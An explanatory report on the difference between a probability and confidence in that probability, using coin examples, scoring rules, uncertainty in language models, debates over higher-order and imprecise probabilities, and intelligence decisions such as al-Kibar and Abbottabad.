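# Probability and confidence in a probability: how people and language models report each

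## Probability and confidence in a probability

A forecaster who gives a probability for an event can also report how sure they are of that probability. People often confuse the two reports, partly because English uses the word "confidence" for both. Suppose coin A has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, while nobody has tossed coin B or knows whether it is weighted. A forecaster can reasonably give each coin a probability of 0.5 of landing heads on its next toss, but be surer of the figure for coin A. That figure is based on 1,000 tosses, while the figure for coin B is based only on having no reason to favour either side.

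Each coin has a fixed chance of landing heads, which a very long run of tosses would reveal. The forecaster does not know this chance but can spread belief over its possible values. The simplest starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before the first toss. Each toss then shifts belief towards the values that made the observed result more probable.

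The curve this process produces is a Beta distribution. Beta(α, β) covers the numbers from 0 to 1, and its height at x is proportional to x^(α−1) × (1−x)^(β−1). With a uniform prior, α is the number of heads so far plus one, and β is the number of tails plus one. Before any tosses, the curve is Beta(1, 1), a flat line. As tosses accumulate, it narrows around the observed share of heads. The probability of heads on the next toss is the mean of the distribution, α/(α+β). Statisticians call this formula the rule of succession, which dates back to Laplace in the eighteenth century.

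| | Coin A | Coin B |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses so far | 500 heads, 500 tails | none |
| Distribution over the chance of heads | Beta(501, 501) | Beta(1, 1) |
| Probability of heads on the next toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Central 95% range for the chance of heads | about 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.025 to 0.975 |
| Probability after one more head | 0.5005 | 0.667 |
| Probability after ten more heads in a row | 0.505 | 0.917 |

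Averaging reduces a curve to one number, and two very different curves can have the same average. The average leaves out second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which probability is the right one to give. Confidence in a probability is the forecaster's view of how sound or settled the estimate is. It is high for coin A, which has little second-order uncertainty, and low for coin B, which has a great deal. Whether that difference should change how anyone bets on the next toss is a separate question.

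High confidence in a probability does not require a high probability. *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes a biased coin that has landed heads in 83% of several thousand tosses, with no pattern that statistical tests could find. That record fixes the chance of heads to within about two percentage points. Coin B after ten straight heads has a higher probability of heads, 0.917, but its central 95% range is much wider, from about 0.72 to nearly 1. Coin A's probability of 0.5 is the least extreme possible, yet it is among the best supported.

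The example assumes a uniform prior, and its result depends on that assumption. An ordinary coin would differ from coin B, even if it were newly minted, because people know from long experience that coins land heads about half the time. A forecaster with that experience would start with a prior concentrated near 0.5 and could be quite sure of that figure before any toss. Some philosophers would also object to giving coin B a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes models in which a set of probability functions represents a person's belief, whereas Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent always has one exact probability.

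### The meanings of "confidence"

The word "confidence" has at least three meanings besides confidence in a probability. The one most likely to cause confusion is answer confidence, the probability that a model's own answer is correct, which is what machine learning papers usually mean by the word. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the capital of France. A language model (a system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) assigns some probability to the answer "Paris", and that probability is its confidence in the answer. They use "uncertainty" only for the spread over all the plausible answers, including Lyon and Toulouse. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, make the same distinction and add that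 the literature sometimes uses the two words interchangeably.

Both quantities are the same for the two coins. A model that answers "heads" has an answer confidence of 0.5 for either coin, and the spread over the two possible answers is at its maximum for both. Answer confidence is a first-order probability, the probability that the model's answer is right. On a yes-or-no question about the future, it is the same as the forecast, because being 70% sure that "yes" is the correct answer means giving the event a probability of 0.7. So a paper can report that a model's confidence is excellent without having examined confidence in a probability.

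A statistician computes a confidence interval from data, using a method whose intervals would contain the true value a stated share of the time over many repetitions of the study. For coin A, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.53, almost exactly the range in the table. But the range in the table contains 95% of the forecaster's belief about this particular coin, given the prior, whereas the 95% in a confidence interval describes how often such intervals would contain the true value over repeated samples. Coin B has a Beta distribution but no confidence interval, because it has no tosses to compute one from.

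An overconfident person is habitually surer than their record warrants. For example, perhaps 70% of the statements they call 90% certain turn out to be true. Overconfidence is a pattern across many judgments, so no single forecast can show it. An overconfident person may have high or low confidence in the probabilities they state. They can state probabilities that are far too extreme while admitting that they have barely looked into the matter.

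Ordinary speech does not separate these meanings. Most listeners will take "I am 70% confident that the governor will win re-election" to mean a probability of 0.7. One forecaster might say it after reading twenty polls that have hardly changed in months, and another after seeing a single early poll, but the sentence would be the same. A third might mean that a statistical model predicts a win and that they trust the model about 70%, which leaves the probability of a win unstated. To report both a probability and their confidence in it, a speaker needs two statements, for instance that the governor has a 70% chance of winning and that this figure is based on limited polling. Some official bodies keep a separate confidence rating for this reason.

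In this report, "likelihood" has its everyday meaning of how probable something is. In statistics, a likelihood is how probable the observed data would be under some candidate explanation. An example is the probability of 500 heads in 1,000 tosses if the coin's chance of heads were 0.6.

### Calibration and proper scoring rules

We can check a forecaster's probabilities against outcomes by measuring calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Liu and colleagues give the equivalent condition for a model's confidence in its answers: for every value of c, a share c of the answers given with confidence c should be correct.

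Calibration alone is a low standard, because in a town where it rains on 30% of days, anyone can be calibrated by saying "30%" every morning. Researchers also check whether events that happen were given higher probabilities than events that do not. Liu and colleagues call this ranking performance when the probabilities are about a model's own answers.

A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, which for a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 that the governor will win scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the governor wins and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if the governor loses.

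Suppose the forecaster believes the probability of a win is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 gives a score of 0.01 after a win but 0.81 after a loss, so the expected score worsens to 0.25. Retreating to 0.5 also gives 0.25. Hoessly (2025) states the general result in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. If the true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is p² − 2pq + q. This is lowest when p equals q, and an error of size ε in either direction adds exactly ε². A forecast that is off by 0.1 therefore adds only 0.01.

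A forecaster who always reports the true probability (p = q) still has an expected Brier score of q − q². This is the lowest possible expected score, and it is 0.25 for an event with a true probability of 0.5 and 0.09 for one with a true probability of 0.1, so the score depends heavily on which questions the forecaster faces. In Hoessly's simulations, perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.167 when true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, while forecasts that were too high by 0.1 had a median score of 0.064 on a different and easier set of cases. A low Brier score therefore does not prove good calibration, and two scores are comparable only on the same or very similar questions.

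These tools grade only the probability. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 on the next toss of either coin, whether it lands heads or tails. Someone who gave 0.5 for one toss of each of a thousand coins like A would be well calibrated. The same would be true for a thousand coins like B if the makers' weightings favoured heads and tails about equally.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning research often describes the difference between the coins with another pair of terms. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about the process. More data of the same kind could reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. Nearly all the uncertainty about coin A's next toss is aleatoric, while much of the uncertainty about coin B's is epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, explains that someone who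 knew the exact distribution of outcomes would have no epistemic uncertainty, even if the outcome itself remained uncertain.

For a coin, low confidence in a probability is roughly the same as epistemic uncertainty. For language models, researchers disagree about whether the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is usable. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the distinction critical because it separates gaps in the model's knowledge from variability in the data. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the popular definitions contradict one another and lose their meaning once a model is in conversation with a user.

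Coin C, adapted from one of their examples, has either two heads or two tails, and the forecaster thinks the two cases equally probable. The probability of heads is again 0.5. A common measure of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the forecast, a measure of spread that equals 1 bit for an even chance, minus the average entropy that would remain if the forecaster knew the coin's chance of heads. This difference is less than 0.001 bits for coin A, about 0.28 bits for coin B and the full 1 bit for coin C, whose chance of heads is either 0 or 1. Other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how many values for the chance of heads remain possible. By that measure, coin C has almost none, because only two values remain, and coin B has the most.

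The boundary between the two kinds also depends on the analysis. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss counts as aleatoric only until somebody knows the coin's physical state well enough to predict the landing better than chance. Chatbots often face the same problem, as when a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. The ambiguity is irreducible unless the model can ask which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues, who found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between estimates of the two kinds across a range of machine-learning methods, which suggests that the estimates largely measure the same thing.

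Liu and colleagues keep the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" but consider them insufficient for language models, where uncertainty also comes from the wording of the prompt and the random sampling of the output. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, attribute the confusion in machine learning generally to using two concepts where the field needs several. Kirchhof and colleagues accept the terms for tasks such as choosing which training data to collect, as long as authors say exactly what they mean by them.

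The objections are weaker for coins A and B than for elections. People can agree that the unknown quantity for a coin is its long-run share of heads. Nobody can rerun the governor's election a thousand times, and how much of the doubt about it counts as "randomness" depends on what the forecaster chooses to treat as knowable. A forecaster can still say that a 70% figure is shaky, and give reasons, without first deciding how much of the doubt is randomness.

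## What uncertainty about a probability adds to a decision

Suppose a ticket pays 100 if a coin's next toss lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. For someone who cares only about average winnings, the ticket is worth 100 times the probability of heads. That is 50 for both coin A, which has 1,000 recorded tosses, and coin B, which has none, however much the widths of their distributions differ. Some statisticians and philosophers have therefore argued that a forecaster may feel second-order uncertainty but has no use for it when choosing.

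### The case against a second order

Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, a paper written in the 1980s, states the objection in general form. Take a forecaster who thinks a coin has either a 60% or a 40% chance of heads and finds the two equally plausible. The probability of heads on the next toss must then be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. A forecaster who gave any other figure would value the same ticket at two different prices, and a shrewd opponent could profit from the gap without risk. In general, if the forecaster gives each candidate probability function Pᵢ a second-order probability PP(Pᵢ) of being the right one, the probability of an outcome w is

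P(w) = Σᵢ PP(Pᵢ) × Pᵢ(w).

The expected value of an action is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Using the formula to split P(w) into two layers leaves this sum unchanged, so it cannot change which action is best. Kyburg concludes that a single joint distribution over candidates and outcomes can replace both layers.

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of subjective probability theory, worried about a regress. If an uncertain probability needs a second-order probability, the second-order probability is presumably uncertain too and needs a third, without end. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) describes two ways the series could stop. Some order may have exact probabilities, though it would be odd for the forecaster to be certain at that level and uncertain below it. Otherwise, some order has no probabilities at all, and the calculation gives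 a range of expected values. Kyburg reports that Savage accepted that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others, but thought this feeling was useful only for deciding which probabilities to revise when they contradict one another.

For a coin, the regress causes no mathematical problem. A forecaster who cannot choose between coin A's narrow curve and coin B's flat one can give each a weight of one half and average them. The average is another curve over the chance of heads, so the third order reduces to the second.

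The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected the idea of an unknown probability. He held that a probability is a person's own degree of belief, so there is no true figure for that person to be unsure of. Pearl (2013) explains the difficulty in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, another paper from the 1980s. A person has only one state of certainty about an event at any time, so it is unclear what a state of certainty about that state would be. Observation cannot settle the question either, because the probability of heads becomes 0 or 1 once a coin has landed.

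### The value of a trial toss

The objection holds for a single toss when nothing can be learned about the coin beforehand, but not when the payoff depends on two tosses. A ticket that pays 100 only if the next two tosses both land heads is worth about 25 on coin A and 33.3 on coin B, because a first head would raise coin B's probability of a second to two thirds.

Uncertainty about a probability also matters when the forecaster can learn before choosing. Consider a bet that wins 100 on heads and loses 100 on tails, which the forecaster may decline. The forecaster's probability of heads is 0.5 for either coin, so accepting has an expected value of zero. Suppose the forecaster can watch one free trial toss before deciding. The value of that toss for coin B is calculated below.

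1. The trial toss has a probability of 0.5 of landing heads.
2. If it lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss rises to 2/3. Accepting the bet is then worth 100 × 2/3 − 100 × 1/3 = 33.3, so the forecaster accepts.
3. If it lands tails, the probability of heads falls to 1/3. Accepting would be worth −33.3, so the forecaster declines and gets 0.
4. The average over the two cases is 0.5 × 33.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 16.7. The bet was worth 0 without the trial, so the trial is worth 16.7.

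For coin A, one more head raises the probability only to 502/1,003, which makes the bet worth about 0.10. After a tail the forecaster declines the bet, so the trial is worth about 0.05. If the trial cost 5, a sensible forecaster would pay for it with coin B but not with coin A, despite having given both coins the same probability.

More tosses would be worth more, up to the value of knowing the coin's exact chance of heads. For coin B, ten free trials are worth 22.7, and knowing the exact chance would be worth 25. For coin A, knowing the exact chance would be worth only about 1.3, because the record already gives a close estimate of it.

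A trial has value only if it could change the choice. If the bet won 300 on heads and still lost 100 on tails, the forecaster would accept it on coin B even after a trial toss landed tails, because its expected value would still be 33.3. One trial toss would therefore be worth nothing. I. J. Good proved a general result about such cases in 1967. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, roughly, as saying that new information has positive expected value for someone with exact probabilities.

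Doctors face the same kind of choice. Pearl quotes an example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, in which a patient at a specialist clinic has a 10% chance of gastric cancer, based only on how common the disease is among people referred there. A doctor may reasonably ask many more questions before deciding whether to do an endoscopy. If the probability is still 10% afterwards, the doctor may reasonably go ahead with the procedure, because further questions would hardly change the estimate.

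### How Skyrms and Pearl answer the objection

The philosopher Brian Skyrms defends higher-order probabilities as a description of how beliefs respond to evidence. He calls a probability "resilient" if new evidence would hardly change it, which is true of coin A's 0.5 but not coin B's. According to Kyburg, Skyrms also used higher-order probabilities to derive a standard rule for revising beliefs when evidence makes a claim more probable without making it certain. The derivation assumes that the relevant conditional probabilities stay fixed. Kyburg accepts this assumption when those probabilities come from known statistics, but not when they are themselves under investigation.

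Kyburg could describe the two coins without second-order probabilities. For the next two tosses of coin B, the probabilities are 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails and 1/6 for each mixed sequence. For coin A, each of the four sequences has a probability of almost exactly 1/4. These are ordinary probabilities of events, and they determine how much the result of one toss would change belief about the next.

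Pearl agrees that no special notation is needed, but he defines confidence by saying that a person is unsure of a probability when they know of conditions that are fairly likely to hold and would change it substantially if they did. In an example he borrows from de Finetti, a football team's chance of winning depends on whether the league suspends a star player (probability 0.6), whether the field is dry (0.7) and whether the players will get a bonus (0.2). The probability of a win ranges from 0.4 to 0.7 across the combinations of these conditions, with an average of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.078. If the forecaster then learns that the star will play and sees a weather report that suggests a wet field, the average rises to 0.556 and the standard deviation falls to 0.063.

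De Finetti warned that a clever choice of conditions could produce any level of confidence for the same probability. Suppose a hidden bell will ring if and only if an ordinary coin lands heads. Hearing it would move the probability of heads to 1, and silence would move it to 0, but nobody becomes less sure of the coin's 50% on learning that the bell exists. Pearl therefore counts only the direct causes of an event and of whatever the forecaster has observed, and excludes the event's consequences, such as the bell's ringing.

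He also separates confidence from access to evidence. If a patient refuses to answer any questions, the doctor knows that questioning will not change the 10%, but is no surer of the figure than before. The value of a trial toss therefore depends on how unsettled the probability is and whether the forecaster can get relevant evidence.

Later work on probabilistic programming, in which people write statistical models as computer programs, adopts Pearl's position. In *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019), higher-order probabilities exist, but they all come from the original model. Even on this view, a complete model of the coin contains the second-order information and the bare report "0.5" omits it, so someone who receives only that report cannot work out what a trial toss is worth.

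### Weight of evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes used the term "weight" for what coin A has and coin B lacks. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way it adds weight, because the conclusion then rests on more evidence. If coin B lands heads ten times and then tails ten times, the probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.917 and returns to 0.5, while the weight of evidence grows with every toss.

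More evidence usually brings more confidence in a probability, but it can bring less. Pearl describes a coin from a gambler's basement that has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of being loaded to land heads 60% of the time and a 10% chance of being loaded to land heads 40% of the time. The probability of heads is 0.5, and the distribution over the coin's chance of heads has a variance of 0.002. Suppose a witness then proves that the gambler loaded the coin, but cannot say which way. The probability is still 0.5, but the variance rises to 0.01, so a forecaster has good reason to be less sure of the figure despite having more evidence.

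### Ellsberg's urns

None of this explains why many people seem to prefer betting on coin A over coin B when there is a single toss and no trial. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist, made the problem famous in 1961 with an urn of 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue and yellow in an unknown proportion. One person draws a marble, and another chooses among bets that all pay the same prize.

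| The bet wins if the marble is | Winning marbles out of 90 |
|---|---|
| red | 30 |
| blue | 0 to 60 |
| red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| blue or yellow | 60 |

Many people choose red over blue when offered the first two bets, and then choose "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow" when offered the last two. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. The first choice implies that r is greater than b. The second implies that b + y is greater than r + y, and so that b is greater than r. No single set of probabilities satisfies both conditions. A dislike of risk cannot explain the choices, because every bet has the same prize. A second-order distribution cannot explain them either, because it averages out to one value each for r, b and y.

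Ellsberg's other version used two urns and works like the two-coin example. Someone who strictly prefers coin A both for a bet on heads and for a bet on tails appears to give each side of coin B a probability below 0.5, so the two probabilities would add up to less than 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these preferences a robust finding for many experimental subjects, but also cites experiments in which they were rarer than people usually assume. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people form these preferences by misapplying a habit of suspicion that makes sense in ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet on an unfamiliar urn may know something about its contents.

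Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a rule in 1982 under which Ellsberg's choices are rational. As Elga describes it, the forecaster has a set of probability distributions and gives each a degree of "epistemic reliability". The forecaster discards the unreliable ones, finds the lowest expected value of each option under the rest, and chooses the option whose lowest value is greatest. With a prize of 90, red is worth at least 30 and blue at least 0, so the rule selects red. "Blue or yellow" is worth at least 60 and "red or yellow" at least 30, so it selects "blue or yellow". Lyon adds in *Vague Credence* (2015) that in their theory the stakes help determine which distributions the forecaster considers.

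### Distributions and intervals

Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule requires representing uncertainty about a probability with a credal set instead of a distribution that averages out to one probability. A credal set is a set of probability functions that the forecaster treats as admissible without averaging them. The lowest and highest probabilities these functions give an event form a probability interval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions and update them in the usual way when evidence arrives.

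The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley defend this approach. Levi argued that a person who has considered the evidence calmly may find that any exact probability would be arbitrary. He also distinguished a person who has an exact probability but cannot report it exactly from one whose belief is itself indeterminate; only the second case challenges standard theory. Walley thought the most important reason for imprecise probabilities was lack of information. Joyce says that someone with incomplete or evenly ambiguous evidence should decline to give exact probabilities rather than divide probability equally among the possibilities.

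Reporting an interval distinguishes ignorance from a well-founded 50%. For a coin known to be fair, the credal set contains only 0.5. For a coin the forecaster knows nothing about, it may include everything from 0 to 1. The difference can also affect the prices a person would accept for a bet. On a common reading, the lower probability sets the most they would pay for a ticket, and the upper probability sets the least they would sell it for. If a ticket pays 100 when the coin lands heads, both prices are 50 for the fair coin. For the unknown coin, with an interval from 0 to 1, the person would pay nothing for the ticket and would not sell it for less than 100.

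A distribution also distinguishes the two coins, but the forecaster has to choose its starting shape. Even the flat curve for coin B is a choice, because a curve that is flat under one description of the unknown quantity may not be flat under another. Suppose a 100-kilometre journey takes between one and two hours, and nothing more is known. Spreading belief evenly over the time gives a 50% chance that the journey takes less than an hour and a half, which means an average speed above 66.7 kilometres an hour. Spreading belief evenly over speeds from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour gives the same event a probability of two thirds. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, uses the general form of this problem to argue against exact probabilities. Using the set of all distributions avoids the problem, because the set is the same whether one describes the journey by time or by speed.

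That set has a serious drawback, which philosophers call belief inertia. If the prior probabilities of a hypothesis fill the whole range from 0 to 1, they still fill it after ordinary updating on any inconclusive evidence, because some of them start so close to 0 or 1 that the evidence barely moves them. Walley responded by treating complete ignorance as a trivial case and starting from slightly narrower sets.

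The coins show how this can work if we start with every Beta curve whose α and β are positive and add up to 2. Before any tosses, the probabilities of heads on the next toss cover everything between 0 and 1. After ten heads in a row, they run from 0.833 to 1, and with coin A's record, they run from 0.499 to 0.501. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that inertia is no problem for a large class of imprecise beliefs. The choice of 2 is still arbitrary, and a larger total would make the interval narrow more slowly.

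New evidence can also widen an interval in odd cases, an effect called dilation. In a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, someone takes a statement you know nothing about and its denial, then writes the true one on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. You cannot tell which side is heads. Before the toss, your probability of heads is exactly 0.5. If the coin lands with the statement showing, it has landed heads if and only if the statement is true, so your interval for heads becomes 0 to 1. The same happens if the denial is showing.

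An interval's width is an unreliable measure of the weight of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one of whom says that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails. The interval for the probability of heads may then be wide even though there is plenty of evidence. An interval also doesn't show which values inside it are more plausible, as a distribution does.

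### Must probabilities be sharp?

Elga's case against intervals uses two bets, one that it will rain tomorrow and one that it will not. Each bet wins 15 if it is correct and loses 10 if it is wrong. A bettor who cares only about money knows that the bets will be offered one right after the other, and that nothing will change their opinion about the rain in between. Accepting both guarantees a gain of 5, so Elga argues that rejecting both is irrational.

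Anyone with an exact probability of rain will accept at least one of the two bets, because the dry bet has a positive expected value if that probability is below 0.6, and the rain bet does if it is above 0.4. If a bettor instead has an interval from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of the dry bet runs from −5 to 12.5, and that of the rain bet from −7.5 to 10. Levi's rule permits any option that is best according to at least one probability in the interval. When each bet is considered separately, the rule therefore permits the bettor to accept or reject it, so the bettor may reject both.

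Elga considers several fixes. The bettor could use the midpoint of the interval, 0.45, but would then have an exact value, 45, for a ticket that pays 100 if it rains. The bettor used an interval in the first place because the evidence did not support such precision. The bettor could instead plan to accept the rain bet after refusing the dry one. Elga objects to this plan with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Once she has refused the dry bet, the rain bet offers her the same payoffs as it would if nobody had offered her the dry one, so he sees no reason why accepting it should be compulsory after the refusal but optional otherwise.

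Chandler replies that Elga has not ruled out the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Suppose the bettor uses this rule and reasons backwards from the second offer. If they had refused the dry bet, they would refuse the rain bet too, because its lowest expected value is −7.5, and end with 0. If they had accepted the dry bet, they would also accept the rain bet, because the two together guarantee 5, while the dry bet alone could have an expected value of −5. The first offer is therefore a choice between 5 and 0, so the bettor accepts both bets.

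Chandler proves that a bettor who follows the worst-case rule will always accept at least one of the two bets, if the bettor is certain that they will choose rationally later, remember the first choice and keep the same opinion about the rain. He also proves that Levi's rule and two other permissive rules can fail even under these conditions. Sahlin and Weirich also defend the worst-case rule in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that his criticisms don't apply to it.

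The worst-case rule sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information, as Elga also points out. For example, suppose a bet on White's coin wins 150 if it lands heads and loses 100 if it lands tails. Before looking at the coin, the bettor gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5, so the bet is worth 25. After looking, the interval for heads is 0 to 1, so the bet's worst-case value is −100 and the bettor declines. A bettor who foresees this would pay up to 25 to bet without looking, whereas someone with exact probabilities would never pay to avoid a free look.

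Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, answer Elga differently, arguing that his assumptions are too strong and that a person with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Elga has shown that an interval determines a choice only when combined with a decision rule, but he has not shown that rational probabilities must be exact. The available rules permit giving up a sure gain, require spurious precision or sometimes give information a negative value.

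### Using a probability and an interval together

Lyon treats an exact probability as a summary of where a belief is centred, and an interval as a summary of how far the same belief spreads. He thinks most beliefs are vague, so even the ends of an interval are too definite. His model combines both summaries by giving each probability a degree of membership in the belief, from 0 to 1. The curve of these degrees can look like a Beta distribution, but Lyon insists it is not a second-order probability.

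Lyon tested whether the interval contains useful information by asking 350 people 30 questions about coming events, including political decisions, album sales and the Academy Awards. For each question, people gave a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess. Lyon averaged the best guesses once with equal weights and once with each guess weighted by 1 minus the width of that person's interval. Suppose Ann's best guess is 0.8, with an interval from 0.7 to 0.9, and Bob's is 0.4, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.9. The equal-weight average is 0.6. With the second method, Ann's weight is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2, so the average is 0.72.

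The weighted averages improved the Brier score by a mean of 7.64% (95% confidence interval 4.20% to 11.07%). When Lyon replaced the best guesses with the midpoints of the intervals and kept the same weights, the improvement was 4.82%. The best guesses therefore contained information that the midpoints lacked, and the widths helped to show whose guesses deserved more weight. These are modest gains from a single experiment with 30 questions, and Lyon calls for repetitions with experts and other kinds of question. They do show a use for the second report that the betting objection overlooks, since a forecaster's confidence can help somebody else decide how much to rely on the forecast, even if it makes no difference to the forecaster's own single bet.

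## Three things that low confidence can mean

A wide probability interval shows that a forecaster is unsure, but not why. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), argue that "confidence" in political and intelligence analysis covers three separate judgments about a probability. The reliability of available evidence is how much an estimate comes from facts about the case rather than the analyst's prior assumptions. The range of reasonable opinion is how widely sensible people could differ about the right figure. Responsiveness to new information is how much the analyst expects further work to change the estimate. An analyst has high confidence in all three senses when the evidence is reliable, the range is narrow and the responsiveness is low.

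None of the three meanings depends on how high the probability is. A doctor may be nearly certain that a patient doesn't have a rare disease merely because few people have it. A second doctor who reaches the same probability after many tests can defend it with evidence about this patient.

### Measuring each kind

Friedman and Zeckhauser explain how an analyst could in principle quantify each of the three from a second-order distribution, but they do not insist that anyone do so. The coin examples in earlier sections show that each can change while the other two stay the same.

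To measure reliability, the analyst compares their present distribution with the one the same evidence would have produced if they had started by treating every hypothesis as equally credible. A small difference means that the estimate depends little on their starting assumptions. For example, coin A's 1,000 tosses turn a flat curve into Beta(501, 501). A forecaster with long experience of ordinary coins might start with exactly that curve for a new coin that nobody has tossed. Both coins then have the same range, about 0.47 to 0.53, and ten more tosses would typically move either probability by less than 0.002. Only the reliability differs, because a flat start would give the same curve for coin A but a flat curve for the new coin.

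The range of reasonable opinion is how widely the analyst's current distribution is spread. Suppose a clerk recorded 1,000 tosses of another coin and 600 landed on the same side, but a smudge hides which side. A forecaster who starts from a flat curve will give heads a probability of 0.5, as for coin A, but the curve now has two peaks, near 0.4 and 0.6, and its central 95% range runs from about 0.37 to 0.63. Suppose also that both coins have disappeared and each forecast is about one last toss whose result nobody has seen. The two forecasters started from the same flat curve, have records of equal length and can learn nothing more, so only the range differs.

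Responsiveness is the analyst's uncertainty about what their estimate will be at some future date. Suppose two forecasters have a flat curve for coin B, which has no recorded tosses. One may toss it ten times before reporting again, while the other can only look at it through a locked glass case. The first forecaster's revised probability has a standard deviation of 0.26, and the second's will not change. Responsiveness therefore depends on the time and money available as well as on the existing evidence.

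A forecaster who starts with a flat curve for coin B and sees no tosses has a difference of zero, the best possible result on the measure of reliability, despite having no evidence. The measure detects dependence on strong assumptions, so a reader would also need to know how much evidence the forecaster had.

Friedman and Zeckhauser define the range of reasonable opinion as the spread of one analyst's beliefs, but in their experiments they describe it as disagreement between people. The two can differ. Everyone who considers coin B may answer 0.5, so nobody disagrees, even though each of them thinks the coin's chance of heads could be almost anything.

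### Al-Kibar and Abbottabad

In 2007, American intelligence officials received reports that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar. Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, later recalled telling President George W. Bush that the reactor was obviously part of a weapons programme. But analysts had found no plant for reprocessing the fuel and no work on a weapon, so Hayden could give the judgment only "with low confidence". By Hayden's account, Bush replied that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, and that low confidence made a strike very difficult to justify. Friedman and Zeckhauser use the exchange to show that officials may be nearly certain of a judgment and still lack the evidence their government needs to defend the use of force.

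Bush also had reason to wait. Analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, and officials had workable ways to learn more about the site in the meantime. Israel destroyed the reactor in an airstrike later that year.

Four years later, President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the probability at 95%, while Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60%. When Obama asked about the gap, Morell explained that counterterrorism officials trusted their methods after a run of successes. Morell himself had worked on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons and had become wary of circumstantial evidence. The disagreement was useful to Obama because asking about it showed him how each side had reasoned.

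When officials first told Obama about the compound in autumn 2010, he asked them to find other ways of gathering information. By spring 2011 they had run out of feasible options without identifying the occupants. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that responsiveness was the only major element of uncertainty that had changed, and that this change was decisive. We cannot fully separate its effect from the risk of waiting, since each extra week also gave the occupants another chance to leave or discover that someone was watching them.

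According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, analysts gave a higher probability, had more reliable evidence and agreed more about al-Kibar than about Abbottabad. Those differences made a stronger case for striking al-Kibar than for raiding Abbottabad, but Bush waited and Obama acted, and responsiveness favoured each president's choice. Their claim that the evidence was more reliable for al-Kibar is hard to reconcile with their use of al-Kibar as an example of unreliable evidence. Perhaps the comparison concerns the reactor itself, and Hayden's low confidence concerned the wider weapons programme.

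The three kinds of low confidence also do not all apply to the probability of a war between the United States and China by 2030. Any estimate is largely speculative, and reasonable people will differ widely. Both facts suggest low confidence. But further study is unlikely to change anyone's estimate much in the time available, so confidence is high in the third sense, and a government will gain little by delaying a decision in order to study the question.

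### What a single rating leaves out

Rating each of the three kinds of confidence as either high or low gives eight possible combinations. The label "low confidence" does not distinguish between them, although they call for different responses. A decision-maker might postpone the choice if the estimate could soon change, or question the dissenters if the analysts disagree. If the evidence is thin and nobody can get more, the decision-maker has to judge whether acting on it would be defensible.

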